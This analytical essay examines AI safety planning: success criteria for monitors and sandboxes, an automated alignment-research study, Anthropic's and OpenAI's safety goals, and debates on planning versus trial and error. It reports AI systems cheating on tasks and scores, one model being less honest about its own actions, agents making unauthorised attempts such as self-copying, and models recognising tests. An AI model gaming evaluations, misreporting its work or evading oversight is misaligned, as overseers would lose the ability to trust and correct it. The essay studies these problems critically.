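These figures don't show whether one missed attempt a year is acceptable. It might be acceptable if the worst an attempt could do was delete some files, but probably not if the agent could copy itself to a server outside the company.

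### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives an unusually good answer to whether the research worked. In the study, copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked as alignment researchers, trying to reduce ten faults in small models, the largest with about seven billion weights. The faults included deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

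Five AI researchers worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After an AI monitor approved the code, the researcher trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The rules banned copying behaviour from a stronger model and using any benchmark data.

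The score combined three to five benchmarks for each fault. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. They also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

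According to Anthropic's summary, the AI researchers closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the AI researchers had not seen. The gains mostly held up in Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated adversarial conversations, and carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The team also paid 28 experienced human researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving them up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human proposal for each fault. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The AI score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of the lead may be luck.

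None of this shows that the methods would be adequate for a model people use. "Mitigate" in the title means only that the models improved, and closing 26% of a gap still leaves most of it open. Nobody had set a level that the models needed to reach. The team didn't test whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the study would not have detected a fault so rare or new that no benchmark exists for it.

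One part of the study came closer to a real product. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it reached a score of 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. The release doesn't make 72% a pass mark, because the study gives no reason to think that 72% was enough or that 65% was too low.

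Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of the cheats resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and none produced a method that the team reported. This low rate also needs careful interpretation, because the tasks had clear scores and real solutions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a much higher rate for the slightly older Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

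Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also explain why even excellent scores leave the later questions open. Developers want to know whether a model will take harmful actions once people rely on it, but they can't safely find out by letting it try. They have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and then judge how much it reveals about the model's behaviour elsewhere. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic raised similar doubts about some common tests, arguing that single questions and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

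### Superalignment: a goal, a deadline and a budget

OpenAI's Superalignment programme had a far more ambitious goal. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI wanted to solve the problem within four years, by July 2027. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team, which it called its "chief basic research bet".

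The announcement did include a test, in which OpenAI planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose and confirm that its techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment. This is a sensible way to check a detection method, because the researchers know what it should find. But OpenAI described the test without specifying what result would count as passing. Even after a perfect result, OpenAI would still have needed to show that techniques that detect faults researchers put into today's models would also detect faults that might arise on their own in a much smarter one.

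It would be harsh to blame OpenAI for not naming a detection rate in 2023, when nobody had built the kind of system it would apply to. OpenAI could more easily have said what it would do if it missed its deadline. It expected to change its research priorities as it learned more, which is a reasonable fallback for a research team. But neither the deadline nor the budget settled whether OpenAI would train a more capable model in August 2027 if the problem was still unsolved.

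The compute pledge was hard to check, even though it specified a percentage. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to 20%, and that its compute came from a general budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One of them said that nobody had ever made clear how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, the team would have received 80 units in total on the first reading and 20 on the second. OpenAI could also have supplied most of the compute in the fourth year, in which case nobody could have shown before then that it had missed the pledge.

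The team was gone by 2025, well before its deadline. This is weak evidence about whether the research could have succeeded, because the team did not get the computing power it was promised or the full four years.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap are much smaller than Superalignment's, and most are easier to check. The table combines the current goals with the older ones in *Previous goals*.

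| Goal | Target date | What counts as success | Status on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retention | April 1, 2026 | Complete an internal report | Met on March 29 |
| "Moonshot" security projects, first step | April 1, 2026 | Choose and start one to three projects | Met by April 2 |
| "Moonshot" security projects, next step | May 15 for one part, later moved to September 30, 2026 | An inventory and cost analysis for a highly secure research environment, and a prototype that traces outputs to a particular model | "Broadly achieved" |
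| Policy proposals | July 1, 2026 | Publish them | Declared met by July 8 |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Check training data, assess alignment, test the alignment arguments thoroughly | Retired, partly met |
| Finding jailbreaks in-house | January 1, 2027 | Match or beat outside participants | Met on October 6 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | "Effective" investigations with little or no human involvement | Open |
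| Monitoring internal AI development | January 1, 2027 | "Comprehensive" records, analysed by AI | Open |
| General security improvements | July 1, 2027 | A "strong majority" of a list | Open |
| Proposal on outside evaluators | December 15, 2026 | Publish it | Open |
| Policy on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | Publish a proposal, or an explanation for not having one | Open |

The goals that only require Anthropic to publish something are the easiest to check, but meeting them does the least to show that a model is safe. The goal on the pace of AI development is almost impossible to fail, because Anthropic could meet it either with a proposal or by explaining why it has none. The goal on investigating attacks is closer to a real safeguard, but "effective" is vague. An outsider would want to know how many attacks the system could miss, and how many innocent customers it could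 wrongly flag, and still count as effective.

Anthropic also published how confident it was of meeting many of the goals. It was only moderately confident about finding jailbreaks in-house, which it called "a research problem", and highly confident about finishing the report on data retention. More developers should do this, since it lets readers tell a difficult goal from one the company had nearly met when it announced it.

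The jailbreak goal had the most demanding test, and Anthropic met it almost three months early. That result shows only that the research worked. Anthropic has become very good at finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological weapons, which is useful, but the result doesn't show how many weaknesses are left. A company could meet this goal by a wide margin because its safeguards were poor.

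### The goals Anthropic changed

Anthropic said it moved the May date for the secure research environment so that the same people could work on general security improvements first. In October it reported that it had built a prototype and the inventory, but hadn't focused on the physical security controls in its description of the project. So "broadly achieved" is fair, though a stricter judge might have said "mostly".

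The Constitution goal matters more for misalignment. In Claude's Constitution, Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants its models to have. Anthropic planned to check a representative sample of its training data against the Constitution, assess each major model's behaviour and thoroughly test its own arguments that the models were aligned. It did much of this, but it tested the arguments less extensively than intended, and it stopped routinely checking the data because the checks found nothing its existing reviews hadn't already caught.

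A check may find nothing new because the data is clean or because the check is bad at finding problems. Anthropic could learn which by planting inconsistent examples in the sample and seeing whether the check finds them. Without such a test, it is unclear whether stopping the check was a sensible way to save effort or a mistake.

Anthropic retired the whole goal on October 19, 18 days after its target date, while it considers which alignment goals would be most useful. It still plans to keep the public Constitution up to date. But the retired goal was the only one under the Roadmap's alignment heading, so Anthropic now has dated goals for security, misuse and policy, but none for alignment.

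Anthropic has to discuss missed goals in its Risk Reports. The August report came out before this target date, so if Anthropic counts the goal as missed, the discussion would belong in a later report. Anthropic has already published the basic facts in its list of updates, including the part that fell short.

### What "very low" risk means

The Risk Reports also address whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published an internal review and a review by METR alongside it.

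This is much more informative than a benchmark score because it is about harm in the world. But one reader could take "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million. They would agree with the sentence but disagree about whether to release the model. Even if Anthropic gave a number, someone would still have to say what number is low enough.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot it could have withheld, including some alarming facts. He is harsher about the policy behind them in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then gets to "decide what is a good argument". Both views seem right. The disclosures help outsiders form their own opinion of the risk, but Anthropic doesn't have to act on their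 opinion.

### What OpenAI wants to see before training continues

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". The proposal addresses whether to keep training when the safety research isn't finished, a decision that DeepMind's agenda and framework left open.

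The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the recommended practices. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its training tasks and check the tasks for opportunities to cheat. They should test their restricted environments with models that try to break out, as OpenAI did during its September pause. A monitoring system should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm. Developers should keep records that neither people nor models can alter. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not a model's later use by employees or customers.

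Most of these recommendations are actions, and a company could take all of them and still have an unsafe training run. One is closer to a success criterion. OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to stop if the rate crosses a set threshold. This is a good measure because a model that recognises tests can make every other result less trustworthy, but someone still has to choose and defend the threshold.

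In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubts the guidelines would be enough but thinks full adoption would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it is. He also quotes press interviews about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back that month. The model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on alignment tests, and in particular was less honest with users about what it had done.

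OpenAI's explanation suggests the criterion that a new model shouldn't be less aligned than the last one. This is easy to apply and doesn't require a definition of perfect alignment. But it works only if the last model was safe enough, and it doesn't account for a more capable model doing more damage with the same faults. If a new model is as likely to exceed its authority as its predecessor but has access to twice as many important systems, the risk has probably grown.

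OpenAI has also written that it will "slow or stop" work when going ahead would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". American government agencies use a similar standard. Their voluntary guidance of October 2026 recommends starting or resuming a training run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This makes clear who should decide, which is an improvement on many company documents. But executives with very different tolerances for risk could all follow it.

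### How a safety case could supply the criterion

Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A safety case can help set success criteria because its writer has to start with the claim that the system is safe enough and work backwards to the evidence. The research team then learns what its method has to achieve.

The company with the monitor could start from its limit of one successful unauthorised action a year. The agent makes 3,650 attempts, and the new monitor misses 73 of them. Suppose the company also runs the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops 99% of the attempts the monitor misses:

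73 × 0.01 = 0.73

Fewer than one attempt a year now gets through, so the monitor that misses 2% of attempts is now adequate. With this sandbox, it could miss up to about 2.7% and still be adequate. The researchers have a target that follows from the decision, and once they reach it, they can stop improving the monitor and work on something else.

A critic can also see that the argument assumes the monitor and the sandbox fail independently. The attempts that get past the monitor may be the most skilful, which may also be the hardest for a sandbox to stop. If the sandbox stops only 90% of them, 7.3 get through each year and the company misses its limit by a wide margin. Even when every test is accurate, the overall conclusion can be badly wrong if the people combining the tests treat them as independent. Bowkis and colleagues think errors like this are a serious danger for AI safety cases.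 They expect the problem to get worse if AI systems do the research, since copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

However, a safety case doesn't supply the limit of one a year. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. Someone has to decide how much risk is unacceptable before a safety case can show that the system poses less. DeepMind's outline of a safety case also leaves that decision to be made elsewhere.

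### Setting the bar for systems that don't exist yet

The company in the example knows that its agent makes ten unauthorised attempts a day, but nobody knows the figure for a model that hasn't been trained yet. A more capable model might make fewer attempts and hide them better, or make none until it had access to something important. Any threshold a company sets now could therefore turn out far too strict or far too lax.

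The record so far supports this objection. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, criticised the first version of Anthropic's policy for lacking rigorous justification for specific numerical thresholds. OpenAI accepts that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complications. Bowkis and colleagues add that most sciences correct their mistakes through trial and error. That may not work with a dangerous enough model, because the first visible mistake could be catastrophic.

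But the objection applies much more to some success criteria than to others. A limit on a system's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe doesn't depend on how the system works, so people can argue about it today, as they do for other dangerous technologies. Not knowing the model matters when researchers try to translate that limit into a test score, such as 20 missed errors out of 200.

Developers can also do part of that translation in advance. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical future model. Anthropic assumed that developers couldn't rule out the model's ability to cause a catastrophe, or to do badly on tests on purpose and undermine monitoring. When a real model arrives, its developers can check which assumptions hold and which parts of the argument they can still use. This is much easier for the next model than for a superintelligence, which is a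 good reason to set the bar one generation at a time.

Setting the pass mark this way has a drawback. If a company wrongly concludes that one model is safe and then uses it to help judge the next, the error can carry over. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish this from the case in which researchers find no solution and know it. A clear pass mark is very useful when researchers know they have failed, because it stops a company from describing the failure as promising progress. It protects much less against a test that passes a dangerous model.

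A developer that argues nobody can say what evidence would show the next model is safe enough can't also claim to have that evidence. It might still have good reasons to go ahead, but then it is arguing that the risk is worth taking. It would do better to publish a provisional standard that others can criticise.

OpenAI's recent proposal for shared capability thresholds has the same gap. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news analysis, points out that OpenAI hasn't settled where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass the first check, which covers monitoring. Rival companies would have to agree on both before the rule could make any of them stop.

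## The argument that safety research should not be planned in advance

Some researchers would say that OpenAI can't settle such details yet and that nobody should expect it to. In their view, safety research advances by experiment, so a plan written years ahead will mostly be wrong about which problems matter.

The best-known version of this dispute dates from 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that a world that survives would have had a written, public plan for decades, and that the people in charge would look for flaws in it themselves. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that he didn't think surviving worlds had a plan in this sense. In the discussion that followed, he added that most worlds don't,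 whether they survive or not.

Christiano conceded, though, that no existing plan was likely to work without heavy revision. He also thought that if the problem turned out to be severe and arrived quickly, people would be much better off starting with a plan that looked workable on paper. He expected the best possible world to have many good plans, even if they weren't the main influence on its decisions.

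The case against planning can be put as three premises:

1. People usually solve large, new technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails, without following a detailed plan.
2. Making advanced AI safe is a problem of this kind.
3. Developers will learn enough from their failures before they meet one they can't undo.

If all three are true, a detailed plan written years ahead would add little, and developers should instead deal with the risks they can foresee and revise their approach as they learn.

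Christiano doesn't fully accept this argument himself. He agrees that people usually learn from failures they can't ignore, but he thinks a company can build a valuable AI product without solving alignment, so market pressure won't force it to solve the problem in time. He therefore expects people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the biggest questions.

### The Wright brothers

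The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who took part in the same discussion, thought the disagreement was mostly about how much detail a plan needs. He doubted that the Wright brothers' successful plan for building an aeroplane would have met Yudkowsky's standards for a plan.

The history mostly supports him. In 1899 Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian Institution to ask what was known about flight. By 1901 he had divided the problem into wings, power and control, and the brothers were working on control with gliders before trying to add an engine. They had to discover most of the rest, including the right wing design, which nobody could have specified in 1899. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures, so they built a small wind tunnel and tested around 200 wing shapes. They flew with an engine in December 1903.

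But the brothers did plan how to survive their mistakes. Otto Lilienthal, the German pioneer whose figures they had used, died in a glider crash in 1896. The Wrights chose a beach with steady wind and soft sand, and at first they kept their gliders close to the ground. Their trial and error depended on surviving the crashes.

Another participant replied to Ngo with much the same point. Yudkowsky claims that trial and error won't work for this particular problem, because there will be no chance to try again after the first serious failure. He doesn't claim that detailed plans are generally better than trial and error.

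### Shah's alternative to a plan

In an online discussion in early 2026, Rohin Shah, first author on DeepMind's agenda, denied that DeepMind's safety plan was to have AI systems do its "alignment homework". He had often heard people say this about every company.

Shah thinks about AI-driven research roughly as he thinks about hiring. There is a lot of work to do, so he wants help from capable people, including people more capable than he is. He has to watch out for someone whose work looks good only because he is bad at evaluating it. But it would be very misleading to say that his safety plan was to hire people and have them do the work. As he recalled, DeepMind's agenda mentions AI-driven safety research mainly among its background assumptions. A critic might believe that nothing else in the agenda could work on very powerful AI, but in Shah's view that belief would not make AI-driven research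 DeepMind's plan.

That seems a fair description of the agenda, but the comparison with hiring is more doubtful. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI forecast *AI 2027*, asked readers to imagine that the new employee comes as ten thousand copies, each thinking 50 times faster than everyone else, and that some of them work in human resources. If the copies are bad hires, they will recruit more like themselves, and the founders may lose control of the organisation.

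Shah answered that human employees also flatter their bosses, mislead their managers and prepare for interviews. If AI had only these problems, he would be optimistic enough to work on something else. But he agreed that the evidence so far shouldn't reassure anyone much about AI systems scheming against people, because current systems aren't capable enough for the evidence to mean much.

Another commenter described a range of ways to use AI in research, from having it watch for cheating to handing it the entire job. A company can avoid handing over the entire job only if today's methods keep working as AI improves, or if people can keep up with the research well enough to direct it. The commenter thought both assumptions were risky.

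A different critic asked whether Shah had a plan for a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people. Shah cited Christiano and said he didn't think it made sense to have a plan in the sense this community uses the word. He said that if he had one, it might be to keep forecasting capabilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. In an interview quoted in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, he puts the usual horizon between "three months and five years". He thinks the defences in DeepMind's agenda could work even for superintelligence, but he expects surprises.

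Shah isn't complacent about working this way. In the comments on his late-2021 dialogue with Yudkowsky, he agreed that nobody had a plan that would justify confidence. He also sketched a future in which developers muddle through and survive, and said humanity would be covering itself in shame by accepting a risk of, say, 5%.

### Apollo and the Manhattan Project

The critic expected any large, important project to have a roadmap, and asked if this matched Shah's experience. Shah said it did for research projects of up to about ten person-years, but not for large and complex ones. He added that people who advise startups don't usually recommend a roadmap either.

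The critic then offered odds of at least ten to one that projects on the scale of Apollo and the Manhattan Project had a high-level roadmap quite early. The critic would count a list of the core technical problems and some plausible solutions as a roadmap, even if the project later discarded every solution.

By that standard, the critic would probably win the bet. When President Kennedy proposed in May 1961 to land a man on the Moon within the decade, NASA had been studying the idea for about two years but had not decided how to get there. The main options were to fly one enormous rocket straight to the Moon, to assemble a spacecraft in Earth orbit, or to send a small lander down from a spacecraft orbiting the Moon. NASA chose the lander in July 1962. Many of its engineers had at first thought this too dangerous, since nobody had yet joined two spacecraft even in Earth orbit.

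The leaders of the Manhattan Project knew by 1942 that they needed enough uranium-235 or plutonium for a bomb, but they didn't know how best to make it. Their scientific advisers recommended pursuing five methods at once, and the project dropped one of them, the gas centrifuge, within months. In 1944, physicists at Los Alamos learned that plutonium made in reactors would react too early in the gun-type bomb they were designing for it. They abandoned the design and reorganised the laboratory around a different one.

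Shah is right that neither project followed a detailed route from the start, though both did begin with a list of problems and candidate solutions, as the critic says. As Shah replied, DeepMind's agenda easily meets the critic's standard. The comparison therefore supports the critic's case much less than it first seemed to, because such a list leaves open what happens if every candidate fails.

Apollo and the Manhattan Project are also famous because they succeeded. To find out how much roadmaps help, someone would have to look at failed projects too, some of which had excellent roadmaps. Both projects also had clear tests of success, such as whether the rocket could reach the Moon. Commercial success is not such a test for alignment, because a badly aligned model may still sell well.

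The Manhattan Project did face one possible error that nobody could have corrected afterwards. In 1942 some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't settle this by trial and error, so they worked out on paper that it wouldn't happen, well before the first test in 1945.

They were right, but careful calculations can still be wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would be inert. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation.

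### Trial and error when a failure can't be undone

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. One of his examples is the Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe. Its engineers had experience from earlier missions, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics extremely well. The probe went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve had leaked small amounts of fuel vapour during 11 months of weightless flight, conditions that no test on Earth had reproduced, and that the vapour exploded when the engine restarted.

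He also discusses the Viking 1 lander, which NASA built to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could correct mistakes after launch. In 1982 they sent an update to fix a battery problem. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the engineers permanently lost contact with the lander and could no longer correct mistakes.

This example is less bleak than Yudkowsky makes it sound, because by then Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years. People sometimes succeed on the first try at things they can't repair. Yudkowsky accepts this, but thinks such success takes far more caution than he sees at AI companies.

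Yudkowsky is mainly replying to people who think gradual progress gives developers many chances. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes one of them, Collier, who argues that if AI advances continuously, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Yudkowsky compares developing AI to starting a shoe company, where the founder can redesign the shoe many times but usually gets only one attempt at the company. Similarly, German troops crossed into France in 1940 one battalion after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between battalions.

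Christiano had anticipated some of this in 2022. He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments before then. He also saw no reason to expect one big leap in ability, since companies train models continuously as the models gradually become more capable.

Shah's position is similar. He says a developer's methods must eventually transfer from AI systems that can't take over to systems that can, and the developer must have dealt with the problems by then. But he thinks this gap is much smaller than the one between Gemini 3, then a recent Google model, and superintelligence. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he admits that a model might behave well until it had enough power to take over successfully. He still expects researchers to make progress in advance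 on the underlying difficulties, such as overseeing a system that is hard to follow.

The two sides are closer than they often sound. In a later comment, Shah points out that someone can believe experiments are extremely valuable and also that developers won't get enough of them. He thinks Yudkowsky believes both. The disagreement is about whether the experiments companies are on course to run will be enough.

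The historical examples can't settle that. The Mars Observer shows that even a small gap between testing and use can be fatal, but not how often one is. Nobody knows whether the gap in AI will be small.

However, Shah's position seems to require a limited plan. If developers must solve certain problems before a system becomes able to take over, someone has to notice when that point is close, judge whether the problems have been solved, and stop if they haven't. In 2022 a reader asked Christiano if the plan was to hold back powerful AI until its known problems were fixed. He replied that he wouldn't call it a plan, but that many people hoped for it and had thought about how to build enough agreement to delay deployment by six months to two years. Safety frameworks have since put part of this into written rules, but the rules mostly cover dangerous capabilities, not unsolved research problems.

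### Planning without predicting the future

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded to the lack of a plan by writing a very detailed one. Its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends, rather than predicts, that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* argues that it won't be enough to "react to things as they come up", partly because people can't react well without knowing what they are aiming for. This is much closer to the written, public plan that Yudkowsky wanted. But a planner who expects to be surprised also needs to know what to do if events don't follow the plan.

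Planners in other fields have methods for this. In the early 1990s, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those that the plan depends on and that could plausibly fail. For each one, they choose signposts, which are early signs of failure to watch for. They also choose shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

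France's border defences before the Second World War show the method's purpose. French commanders left a gap in the Maginot Line, their line of forts, at the Ardennes forest. By Yudkowsky's account, they expected a German army to need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which would leave time to bring up troops. The French ignored war games that suggested Germany might get through. Those war games were a signpost, but nobody was obliged to respond to them. Keeping a strong reserve behind the forest would have been a hedging action.

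Adaptive policy pathways, a method that Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands developed for water management, adds a sequence of options. Planners work out what conditions would make each measure inadequate and what they could switch to. They then choose a trigger that leaves enough time to switch.

London's flood defences are a good example. The Thames Barrier has protected the city from storm surges since the early 1980s. In its Thames Estuary 2100 plan of 2012, the Environment Agency expected the water to rise by about 90 centimetres by the end of the century, but it also considered rises in extreme water levels of up to 2.7 metres. It planned to maintain and improve the existing defences and protect land it might need for new ones, rather than build for one forecast. It would decide later whether to upgrade the barrier or build another. Meanwhile, it would monitor ten indicators,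 including sea level and the condition of the defences, and bring decisions forward if the indicators changed faster than expected. After a review in 2023, the agency moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how to set the trigger. Suppose that the present barrier can cope with 100 centimetres of sea-level rise and that a replacement takes 25 years to design and build. The planners should start work when the rise reaches:

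trigger = limit − (rate of rise × lead time)

If the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year, the trigger is 100 − 25 = 75 centimetres. At 2 centimetres a year, it is 100 − 50 = 50 centimetres. The planners don't have to know today which rate is right, as long as they measure the sea, keep updating the rate, and start building when the water reaches the trigger.

A developer could treat the assumptions in the 2026 discussion in the same way. The entries below are invented:

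| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's oversight methods keep working as models improve | Reviewers miss more planted errors with each new model | Put more researchers on oversight | Fund methods that rest on different assumptions |
| People can keep up with AI-driven research | Human experts increasingly disagree about whether a result is sound | Build better tools for checking research | Slow the automated research until people catch up |
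| Serious problems appear before a model can take over | Monitors fail to catch models that researchers have deliberately misaligned | Test monitors on more capable models | Stop training well below the estimated danger point |

None of these entries predicts how AI will develop or which research will succeed. Each could become part of a plan if the developer added a threshold and named someone to act on it.

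### How far this answers Shah

In another exchange, around February 2026, a commenter told Shah that DeepMind's agenda couldn't count as a plan unless it dealt with the main ways it might fail. The commenter asked how likely amplified oversight was to fail, what DeepMind would do if it did, and whether it would then be too late to seek a pause.

Shah agreed that the agenda didn't cover this, but replied that people outside AI safety don't expect it of a plan. He gave the example of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which he expected had no long section on what would happen if the United Nations became deadlocked. The commenter checked and found he was right, but argued that the plan hardly needed one, since everyone could see that the nuclear arms race would resume. By contrast, the commenter had little idea what DeepMind would do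 if amplified oversight failed, and so couldn't judge whether society should let the company go ahead.

Adaptive planning answers a large part of Shah's objection. He is surely right that he can't foresee every problem, but the Environment Agency has a plan even though it can't foresee the sea level in 2100. His alternative, which is to forecast risks, address them and repeat, is fairly close to such a plan. It lacks a rule for what to do when he forecasts a risk and can't work out how to address it.

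Other parts of the objection still hold. Nobody knows how long it will take to find a reliable way of supervising a superintelligence, or whether one exists, so the lead time in the formula is a guess. Engineers can estimate the lead time for a flood barrier because they already know how to build one.

That guess matters more if capabilities grow exponentially. In February 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, interpreted METR's measurements as showing that the length of task models can complete had a doubling time of at most three to four months, though he warned that the latest figure was very noisy. If some measure of danger doubles every four months and a replacement method takes 12 months to develop, the measure will double three times while the researchers work, so they have to start when it is at an eighth of the dangerous level. If the work takes 24 months, they have to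 start at a sixty-fourth. A similar mistake about the flood barrier, where the work takes 50 years instead of 25, would only move the trigger from 75 centimetres to 50 at the slower rate.

The signposts are also less trustworthy than measurements of the sea, because a model may behave differently when someone measures it. A list of assumptions includes only those somebody thought of, so it gives little protection against the kind of surprise Shah expects. A general hedge, such as being able to stop any training run quickly, is more useful against such surprises than another signpost.

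A company can also commit to a safety measure too early. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah says that two or three years earlier, people liked the idea of adding safety research to models' training data so that the models would be better at helping with it. Opinion has since almost completely reversed. Researchers now worry that such data could teach a model to imitate a malicious AI or show it how to evade safeguards. A company that had promised to add the data would have had to break its promise or do something its own researchers thought harmful.

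This argument is strong against promising to use a particular method, but much weaker against a partial plan of the kind Bratman describes, which would specify only how the company would respond to failure and leave it free to change its mind about training data. The company could still regret such a plan if its test measured the wrong thing, but it could limit the damage by setting a date to review the test and requiring someone outside the research team to approve any change.

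Shah also doubts that commitments work, because a company that wants to get out of one usually can. He would rather have outside auditors who know a company in detail and publish what they find. He thought a commitment to give such auditors access would be better than most but could still backfire, for example if an auditor with weaker security leaked information about weapons.

Auditors would notice things that a written rule misses. But an auditor who finds that oversight has failed can assess the company's response much more fully if the company has already written down what that response should be. Shah trusts Google's statements more than its rivals' because Google is so cautious about what it says it will do, but even a cautious company could describe how it intends to respond and how it might revise that plan.

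## Whether developers and critics use the words consistently

None of the main safety documents from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta has "plan" in its title. The companies call them approaches, frameworks, policies and roadmaps, but other people keep calling them plans. A typical headline, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents* (Kahn, 2026), refers to a document that DeepMind calls a roadmap and labels "v0.1".

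The loose usage causes trouble when someone says that a company has no plan. They may mean that the company hasn't published one, that what it published lacks an essential part, or that the methods in it won't work. The company would need to answer each complaint differently.

### "Safety plans" that aren't plans

In *I read every major AI lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2024) summarised the safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had at the time. She then gave her own opinions under the heading "These are not 'plans'". She had used "plan" in her title because people usually call the documents that.

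Hastings-Woodhouse expects a plan to specify which tests a company will run and when, and which score leads to which safeguard. It would also give evidence that the test can detect the danger and that the safeguard can contain it. She called part of Anthropic's policy a "plan to make a plan". The 2024 frameworks settled some of the timing. OpenAI would test again whenever effective compute (a measure that accounts for both computing power and better algorithms) had more than doubled, Anthropic after a fourfold increase, and DeepMind after a sixfold one. But none of the companies said exactly which tests it would run on future models, or what score would make it act.

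That phrase fits DeepMind even better, because the "response plan" in its framework is something it will write only after an alert.

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledged that none of the companies had advertised its framework as a plan, and that they might have more detailed versions in private. Her main complaint was that Anthropic hadn't yet defined its fourth safety level, ASL-4, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that models might reach it as early as 2025. That would be just as worrying whether or not anyone had called the policy a plan.

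Her test is stricter about evidence than the three-part definition of a plan, which requires a success criterion but no proof that the criterion is a good one. But she doesn't ask who decides, so a framework could pass her test even if the chief executive were free to ignore every result.

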